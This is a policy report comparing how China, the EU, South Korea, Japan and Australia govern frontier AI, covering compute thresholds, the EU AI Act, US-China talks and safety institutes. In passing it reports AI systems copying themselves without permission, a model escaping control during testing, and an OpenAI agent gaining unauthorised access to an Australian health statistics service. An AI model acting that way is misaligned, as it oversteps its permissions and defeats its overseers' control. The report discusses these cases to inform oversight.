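Chinese compute policy focuses mainly on building capacity. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for self-reliance in high-performance chips and computing infrastructure, which is understandable given American export controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission observed that China's leaders had pressed AI companies harder to use domestic hardware than to change how they train their models.

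A provider has to register if its service might influence public opinion, however much compute went into the model. This rule has one advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it still covers a popular chatbot trained with little compute. But registration gives officials no warning of a very large training run. The World Internet Conference's contributors also avoided a fixed compute threshold and defined frontier AI by capability. Zhang and colleagues suggest a limited form of compute oversight in which authorities and data-centre operators watch for an AI system copying itself without permission. Operators could then cut off its hardware.

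### A change of policy or a diplomatic position

Observers disagree about how seriously to take this language. The case that it reflects a real change rests largely on statements made for a domestic audience. Xi raised early warning and emergency response at a Politburo session, and the state's emergency planners listed AI in a domestic document. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called in a *People's Daily* article for an AI emergency mechanism with regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, told the 2026 political meetings that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. The changes between the two versions of TC260's framework also suggest that its experts are following the technology and revising their views.

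There is also evidence for the diplomatic reading. TC260 said in the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is part of Xi's foreign policy. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that wants to lead those countries gains from looking more responsible than Washington. Geopolitechs judged in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that China seemed to treat AI talks partly as a way to stabilise relations with the US, as it had treated climate talks.

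The two motives are compatible, and the domestic documents make it hard to believe that the language is only for show, since officials in several parts of the state now plan for AI emergencies. The sceptics have a stronger case about what developers are required to do. China was early to write binding rules for AI and enforces a pre-release assessment, so the lack of a required test for weapons or loss-of-control risks reflects its priorities, not a lack of legal capacity. Adding such tests to registration would be much better evidence of a change than another framework.

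### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The US sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing on guardrails there, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

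The US and China held a new round of AI talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Before the talks, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The two teams met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

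The visit produced the autumn's only written commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, with AI seventh. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese text and the American one, which is almost the same. The Chinese text schedules the next exchange "in" November and the American text "by" November. The American text also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

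The promise of another exchange is the firmest part of the agreement because it had a date. The incident channel is only an intention, and neither text names the office that would answer a call, defines an incident or sets a deadline for opening the line. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for a call, but neither text would oblige either government to make one.

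The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article attributes this to Xi alone, records no reply from Trump on the subject, and does not mention guardrails, military AI or a new round of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day. However, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two men had agreed on minimum guardrails.

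Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a television interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but later said the rule was that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version is narrower because it would leave smaller operations to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. A spoken account by one side is weak evidence of a shared commitment, and even a firm rule on military decisions would not cover a civilian model that escaped its developer's control.

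Competition continued during the summit week. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders' support would produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides could evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learned. CAISI can do part of this for the US. China has capable laboratories and a regulator with power over releases, but it has not told that regulator to test for catastrophic risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

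## European Union: growth plans beside a binding law

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is the EU's closest equivalent to a national AI strategy, and it contains almost nothing on catastrophic risk. EU legislators had already addressed the subject in the AI Act of 2024, which the Commission enforces for the most capable models. The EU has stricter legal duties on catastrophic risk than the United States or China, even though its plan covers the subject less than their strategies do.

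### What the action plan pays for

The Commission wants Europe to become "a leading AI continent" and says the global race for leadership "is far from over". The table shows how many of the plan's 32 "key actions" are in each chapter, and the main sums of money.

| Chapter | Key actions | Main sums |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 12 | €20 billion for large data centres; €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories |
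| Data | 3 | None |
| Research and adoption | 8 | Nearly €700 million |
| Skills | 7 | None |
| Compliance with the AI Act | 2 | None |

The €20 billion is for AI infrastructure, especially for up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. It is part of a wider drive to raise €200 billion for AI. These are targets more than budgets, because the EU hopes to attract much of the money from private investors with grants and guarantees. The €10 billion covers 2021 to 2027.

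The two actions on the AI Act help companies comply with it. The Commission promised to open a service desk by July 2025 to answer their questions, and to hold a consultation on which rules they found difficult. The plan gives the service desk no budget and no role in testing models.

The Commission expects the next generation of models to move towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities", and wants investors to help European companies develop it. It does not discuss what might go wrong if they succeed. The nearest thing to a safety commitment is that it intends to work with like-minded partners on "safe, trustworthy and human-centric" AI. The Commission also wrote that, in principle, the EU should gain experience with the AI Act before considering any new AI legislation. Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* describes the plan as a strategic shift that puts industrial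 competitiveness alongside regulation.

### Which models the law covers

The European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

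A developer can estimate in advance which side of the threshold a model will fall on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model uses about two of them to make a prediction and the training program about four to work out corrections. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is:

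6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

This is 60 percent of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply, but it would if the developer trained the same model on 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission's plan would take European developers well past the threshold of 10^25 operations. The gigafactories are meant to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". A model that used 100 trillion parameters for every token would cross the threshold after training on only 17 billion tokens. A gigafactory's 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days if each could perform 10^15 operations per second and training used 40 percent of that capacity.

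The presumption can be wrong for models above or below the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) outlines how a developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Annex 13* (Mishcon de Reya) lists the size of the model and of its training data among the criteria, and the Commission can also consider the number of users and the model's access to tools. Designation matters more as developers find ways to improve models without additional training.

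The European Commission can change the threshold without proposing a new law. Its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Raising it would exempt some developers from the duties, although the Commission could still designate their models one by one.

### What developers have to do

A developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before training ends, as the US government would have under the reporting rule that Trump revoked. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. It must also publish a list of such models,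 according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

Four further duties follow under Article 55 of the EU AI Act:

- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and documents the adversarial tests.
- **Mitigation.** It assesses and reduces systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reporting.** It reports serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".
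- **Security.** It protects both the model and the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

The security duty is broader than the American action plan's standards for military and intelligence data centres. CSIS points out that the evaluation duty does not require an outside tester.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. British ministers have no general power of this kind.

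Withdrawal would remove a dangerous model from the European market but would not stop the developer from running it in California.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives the Commission misleading information or denies it access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect companies from arbitrary penalties, but they make fines a slow response to a dangerous model.

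### The Code of Practice

The duties in Article 55 are loosely worded, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to meet them. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and publishes at least a summary. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. CSIS found that the Code also protects whistleblowers and sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity, which makes the requirement to report "without undue delay" much easier to enforce.

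Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

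### What the simplification package left alone

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing practical difficulties that companies and others had raised in consultations that year. The final version postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

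The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports the new dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for frontier models stayed on schedule. The official text of July 2026 shows no amendments to the 10^25 presumption or the fines, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned.

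The EU gave way to complaints about regulation without weakening its main protection against catastrophic risk. One reason may be that the frontier rules affect far fewer companies than the high-risk rules. The Commission also enforces the frontier rules itself, whereas the high-risk rules depend largely on national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the single contact point for market surveillance.

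### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face hack. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff, even though Britain's law is weaker.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident late, from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to another Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU about the hack under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post.

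On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies, had found the supervision "very cooperative" until then. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty, or nearly one for each person in the evaluation unit. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small team find out what companies do not report.

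Officials then began to mention the strongest penalty in public. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

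Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which could exempt an unreleased model that escapes during a test. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", and this duty would mean little if it began only at release. A company would also find it hard to claim the exemption for a model it was already selling in Europe. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the EU's rules will have the same gap on internal testing that British MPs found in the UK's.

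The Commission had opened no formal case by 6 December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month but might slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the incidents had happened in the summer, and the models involved were changing much faster than the procedure was moving.

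### What member states add

Since the Commission enforces the rules for frontier models, a French or German strategy has little room to create legal duties for developers of those models. The two governments can still contribute expertise and diplomacy. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in early 2025. In UK AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Germany agreed to work with Britain so that developers build advanced AI safely and its risks are "rigorously understood and managed". The agreement is a statement of intent, since it sets no test or date.

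The Dutch government explains this division of labour openly in its *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026). It plans to influence AI rules through diplomacy in Brussels and to build coalitions with like-minded countries elsewhere. On 22 September 2026 it published the most ambitious product of such a coalition so far, a call by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission for control of frontier AI.

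*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

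Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, heads the list of signatories, which also includes Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, von der Leyen for the Commission, and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories' only direct authority over the companies that build most frontier models therefore comes from controlling access to their own markets.

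The statement counts only as an intention under the five grades. It calls for mandatory testing, but no signatory promises to pass a law by a certain date, and UN members need only "consider" the new body. The precedent is discouraging. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at Seoul in 2024 to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. More than two years later, states had yet to agree on these thresholds, and the 21 countries were still asking for them.

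The call that von der Leyen signed is stricter than EU law in its request about outside experts, because the AI Act lets developers test their own models. The Commission could act on the request by proposing an amendment to the Act, although its action plan advised against new AI legislation until the EU had gained experience with the existing rules.

### Does the law hold back European companies?

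European industry made its main objection before the Act became law. In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), the technology trade association DigitalEurope and its co-signatories warned legislators about the planned rules for general-purpose models. Only 8 percent of European companies used AI, against a 2030 target of 75 percent, and Europe had barely 3 percent of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion). The association argued that Europe needed companies that could lead in AI, including with general-purpose models.

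By these numbers, Europe was already behind before the law existed, so the law cannot have caused the gap. The action plan offers other explanations. A permit for a European data centre often takes more than 48 months, and the EU has less data-centre capacity than the United States or China. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, focuses on access to foreign models because of the "extremely high costs" of a European frontier project.

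Defenders of the law also think it can help European companies. The Commission calls safety "a selling point" for European AI. The European AI Forum, an industry group, lists the regulatory framework among Europe's strengths and asks for public investment in European models to triple. The Forum has an interest in subsidies, but it would probably have asked for less regulation if it thought regulation was the main obstacle.

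The objection is strongest against the high-risk rules, which can burden a small company that sells recruitment software, and the EU has postponed those rules. It is weaker against the duties for frontier models. Only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk when the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) came out, and a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to test it.

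The law may hurt Europe mainly because Europe depends on foreign developers. European businesses lose when an American company delays a release, and they would lose more if the Commission recalled a model their products were built on. The Commission will therefore have an economic reason to hesitate before ordering a recall, its strongest power, at least until Europe has frontier models of its own.

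## South Korea and Japan: AI laws with national plans

South Korea and Japan each passed a general AI law and then wrote a national plan under it. The Korean law, like the EU's, puts safety duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. The Japanese law relies on cooperation and has no penalties, and the government has promised a bigger testing institute. Comparing the two countries gives only a rough test of whether a legal threshold or a funded institute gives a state more oversight of frontier models, because South Korea also has an institute.

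### The Korean threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act and its enforcement decree, in which the government sets the detailed rules, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI in ten sectors, and "high-performance" AI, the category aimed at frontier models.

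In its notice for the decree, the science ministry set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). By the rule of thumb used for the EU threshold, a model with a trillion parameters would reach that total after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the number as operations per second, which would be a million times the speed of the smallest clusters that Biden's order made owners report.

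Article 32 of the Act contains the safety duty. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that details it. Developers have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the government. The draft's test for frontier systems included risk-based criteria as well as compute. The decree applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. The official translation from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) also lists an article on appointing a domestic agent, which gives officials a contact in Korea.

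Korean officials called these duties a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026, Korea Herald). South Korea may be the first single country to have them, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months.

When the ministry published its draft in September 2025, no model in South Korea or abroad met the threshold, according to Asia Business Daily, though the government expected some to meet it soon. The newspaper traced the number to a US national security memorandum. The executive order that Trump revoked used the same threshold, which is ten times the European one. Developers have released several generations of models since the draft, so some have probably crossed the threshold, but we can't tell how many from the ministry's 2025 statement.

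South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, and a company can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The EU can impose fines several hundred times larger. The Korean law also started with a grace period, which officials said they might extend depending on international standards and the market. One serious evaluation could easily cost a frontier developer more than the fine for refusing to do it. The duty may still have some effect, because most large companies would rather not openly defy a government order.

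ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called compute thresholds "blunt" and criticized the Act for burdening companies with reports instead of looking at how their systems perform. ITIF is a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation. Its criticism of reports has some merit for catastrophic risk, since a developer can file a complete risk management plan for a model it has tested badly. But officials also need information about a model to assess its performance, and the reporting duty is one way to get it.

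Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, summarised in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the Act lacks an adequate safety regime for such models, even though Article 32 was already in force. Another bill would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that the Act still left it unclear who had which duties, and that it lacked procedures for deciding who was responsible when an AI system acted by itself and caused an accident.

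### What the Korean institute does

Article 12 of the Act also gives the Korean AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which CAISI lacks. The institute classifies risks, develops a safety framework and evaluates models. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of dangers that need to be managed nationally, including models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Loss of control is therefore within the institute's remit. The institute also helps the government respond to national security risks and runs a consulting service, according to its page *AI Safety Policy*.

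Requiring developers above the threshold to submit safety results is of little use unless someone competent reads them. A ministry that also promotes the AI industry is not ideally placed to do this. The institute has the right expertise, and its evaluators could compare a developer's account of a model with their own tests.

### A plan to reach third place

South Korea's plan came out a month after the Act took effect. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) is both the national AI action plan and the Act's basic plan for 2026 to 2028. The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, wrote the plan and approved it on 25 February, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026).

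The main aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. President Yoon Suk Yeol set this goal in September 2024 in the *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), and Lee Jae-myung's government kept it.

The plan has 99 tasks, divided into 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and usually a deadline. Of these, 81 were due in the first quarter of 2026, which ended less than five weeks after the committee approved the plan. Another 185 were due by the end of the year. The table lists the recommendations most closely related to frontier risk.

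| Task | Commitment | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Science ministry and safety institute draw up a programme for advanced AI safety, with continuous evaluation over a system's life | End of 2026 | Task with a date |
| 99 | Safety institute leads work on a safety framework compatible with foreign rules | End of 2026 | Task with a date |
| 10 | Science ministry and privacy regulator plan measures against AI agents that malfunction, misuse permissions or bypass policies | End of 2026 | Task with a date |
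| 11 | Intelligence service sets up adversarial testing of AI in the public sector | Mid-2027 | Task with a date |
| 11 | Intelligence service prepares for AI-assisted CBRN threats through research and international cooperation | None | Intention |

These commitments are firmer than the American ones because the Korean institute has until 31 December 2026 to produce something whose existence outsiders can check. The measures on agents are also more specific than those in most official texts on control. A note in the plan lists activity logs, blocks on unauthorised actions, approval of permissions and the ability to audit an agent afterwards.

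The CBRN recommendation is much weaker, although the committee named five other bodies to help, including the disease control agency and the nuclear safety commission. It mentions dangerous viruses and gene synthesis but does not require anyone to test whether a model can help make such viruses.

In the last of the 99 tasks, the committee calls public safety a top priority for the country's survival and prosperity. It also argues that winning in AI safety technology would mean winning the global competition for trust. This argument gives a government that wants to rank third in AI a reason to spend money on safety, but it favours work that can be exported or shown at a summit.

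Other parts of the plan would increase the need for the safety work. The science ministry is to found a "national superintelligence institute" by the end of 2026, devoted to artificial general intelligence and other technology that could change the global balance of power in AI. The plan's entry on the institute covers staff, money and independence, but not safety. The government also wants at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028.

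The ministry was due to survey the country's existing AI chips by mid-2026. The committee listed the survey alongside a plan for allocating government chips, and did not propose using it to find risky training runs. The survey could still be a first step towards compute oversight, since officials would learn who has large clusters.

The committee wrote that it had first considered delaying enforcement of the Act and amending it, but settled for proposing changes later because of practical constraints, including negotiations with the National Assembly. It asked the ministry to set up a group on amendments by mid-2026. The proposals include less paperwork, lighter duties for businesses that use AI, and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for what others do with a model. Another would protect everyone an AI system affects, not only its users. None of the listed changes would raise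 or remove the compute threshold.

### Japan's promise to its institute

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to adopt a basic plan and lets it issue guidelines and study risks. The cabinet adopted the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It favours voluntary action by companies, so Japan depends on its AI Safety Institute for technical knowledge of the models.

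The Japanese government promised to "immediately" double the institute's staff. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had already reported this target when the plan was a draft. The cabinet's benchmark was Britain's AISI, with about 200 people, which doubling would match only if the Japanese institute already had about 100. The plan doesn't give the institute's current headcount or a budget for the expansion. Outsiders could check the doubling if they knew the starting headcount, but the plan sets no date except "immediately", so the promise is best graded as an assigned task.

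The list of risks in Japan's first plan was mostly about errors, discrimination, privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks. The government had said it would revise the plan about once a year, but it adopted a new one after less than seven months because AI agents had developed so quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) adds two risks to the list: large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and cyberattacks that an AI system plans and carries out by itself. It also gives the police the lead in responding to crimes and terrorism that use AI, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks. Its governance section calls for technical controls on AI but does not discuss a system that resists its operators.

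The institute's job became more demanding. It now has to:

- evaluate highly capable frontier models, to help deter events that threaten national security;
- assess the cyber abilities of AI models;
- collect and share information on AI vulnerabilities and incidents from other countries;
- help write guidelines for the safe development and use of AI agents.

The second plan also calls for a mechanism to feed the institute's results into the rules and work of other ministries, but the Japanese government set no date for it. The American plan had nothing like it for CAISI's findings.

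The government's promise on staff became vaguer. In July 2026, it wrote that it had "strengthened the functions" of the institute and promised to "expand staffing" by recruiting technical experts, but it did not repeat the target of doubling staff or report how many people had joined. The institute may have already reached the target, or the government may have stopped using it.

Japan's government adopted its guidelines for AI developers and users in December 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published in March, covers the institute's evaluation methods and guides, international standards and cooperation with other countries. This work is useful, especially for companies that want to test their own systems, but it is weaker evidence of oversight than a test of a particular frontier model, because a developer can ignore a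 guide.

### Which approach gives more oversight?

The best argument for a legal threshold is that it covers developers who would rather not cooperate. A company with a worrying result has the most reason to refuse to work with the Japanese institute, but South Korean law would prohibit it from withholding that result.

A statute is also harder to get rid of than a budget. The Korean strategy committee wanted to delay the Act but could not. A Japanese government that lost interest in the safety institute could stop recruiting for it, and might not have to announce the decision.

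The argument for an institute is that it can start immediately and choose which models to test. It can test any model its staff can download or buy access to, regardless of training compute. An evaluator in Tokyo could test a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would fall below the Korean threshold. CAISI and Britain's AISI have each completed dozens of evaluations without any power to compel developers.

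But Japan can probably expect less access than those two institutes, since one belongs to the developers' own government and the other is unusually well funded. Japan would have to persuade the same American companies to share their models with one more government. Its second plan promises more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, which may help but does not give the institute a right of access.

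So far, the Korean threshold has probably added little to what officials could learn through voluntary requests. No models were above it at the start, and the fine for defying an order is trivial for a frontier developer. The design would be fairly easy to improve. The government can change the compute figure without a new Act because it is set by decree, and the duty to submit results would be much more useful if the safety institute checked them. Japan would first have to create such a duty. It may do so, since its second plan tells ministries to keep reviewing the AI Act as frontier models become more capable.

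It is too early to tell how either system handles a developer that refuses to cooperate. The Korean Act has been in force for less than eleven months, the safety institute's framework is not due until the end of December, and Japan's second plan is less than five months old. It would help to know how many developers have submitted safety results in South Korea and how many frontier models the Japanese institute has tested before release.

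## Australia, Canada and India: safety institutes in place of binding rules

Australia and Canada each proposed binding rules for AI, but by the end of 2025 neither government was pursuing them and both were funding a safety institute. India never produced a bill and relies on guidelines, with an institute for the technical work. All three countries' approaches were much like Japan's until November 2026, when the Australian government announced plans to impose legal duties on frontier developers.

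### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing and human oversight. Its consultation paper classed advanced general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody could foresee all their uses, so frontier models would have had to meet the guardrails.

The government gave up mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, called this "a major reversal". Ministers now thought existing law was sufficient and that the new institute could help with any minor changes needed for specific harms. It was not quite clear whether the decision was permanent. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote both that Labor had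 "dumped" the guardrails and that it was "pausing" the work.

The plan is mostly about growth. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes its aim as a "more competitive, productive and resilient" economy. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the government wanted to make Australia more attractive to AI investors, after pursuing a more safety-oriented strategy.

The plan's main commitment on advanced AI is the AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced a week earlier. The institute is to monitor and test AI systems and share information about their capabilities, risks and harms. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* adds that it would coordinate with regulators and that Australia would join the international network of institutes. Its budget is A$29.9 million, according to CBA Newsroom's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government*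 (2025). That is only about a sixteenth of the £240 million that Britain set aside for AISI's work, though the two sums may cover different periods.

The institute was slow to start. It was still recruiting in March 2026, when Bello y Villarino and Fraser wrote in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026) that the plan "isn't much more than a single dot point". The government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. In July a minister described the institute as fully operational, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney. Yet Fraser (2026) reported later that month that the government had only recently appointed the institute's general manager.

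### From a speech on standards to six duties

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese began to change course in July 2026. In a speech at the University of Sydney, he promised to put national AI standards into law, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a bill was expected in early 2027. Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", but the rules he described were mainly about data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists and writers. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) also mentions a response to extremists' misuse of AI.

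A group of ministers published a list of AI safety priorities the following week. The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work and consumer protection, all of which address everyday harms. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had distinguished such harms from frontier risks and described the institute as an important part of the government's response.

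Frontier risk became much harder to leave to a small institute after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. On 10 November the government announced its response, which White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, summarises. Frontier developers would have to:

- assess the risks of their systems and add cybersecurity safeguards;
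- keep security controls in place during development as well as deployment;
- have third parties evaluate their models;
- report incidents to the government;
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

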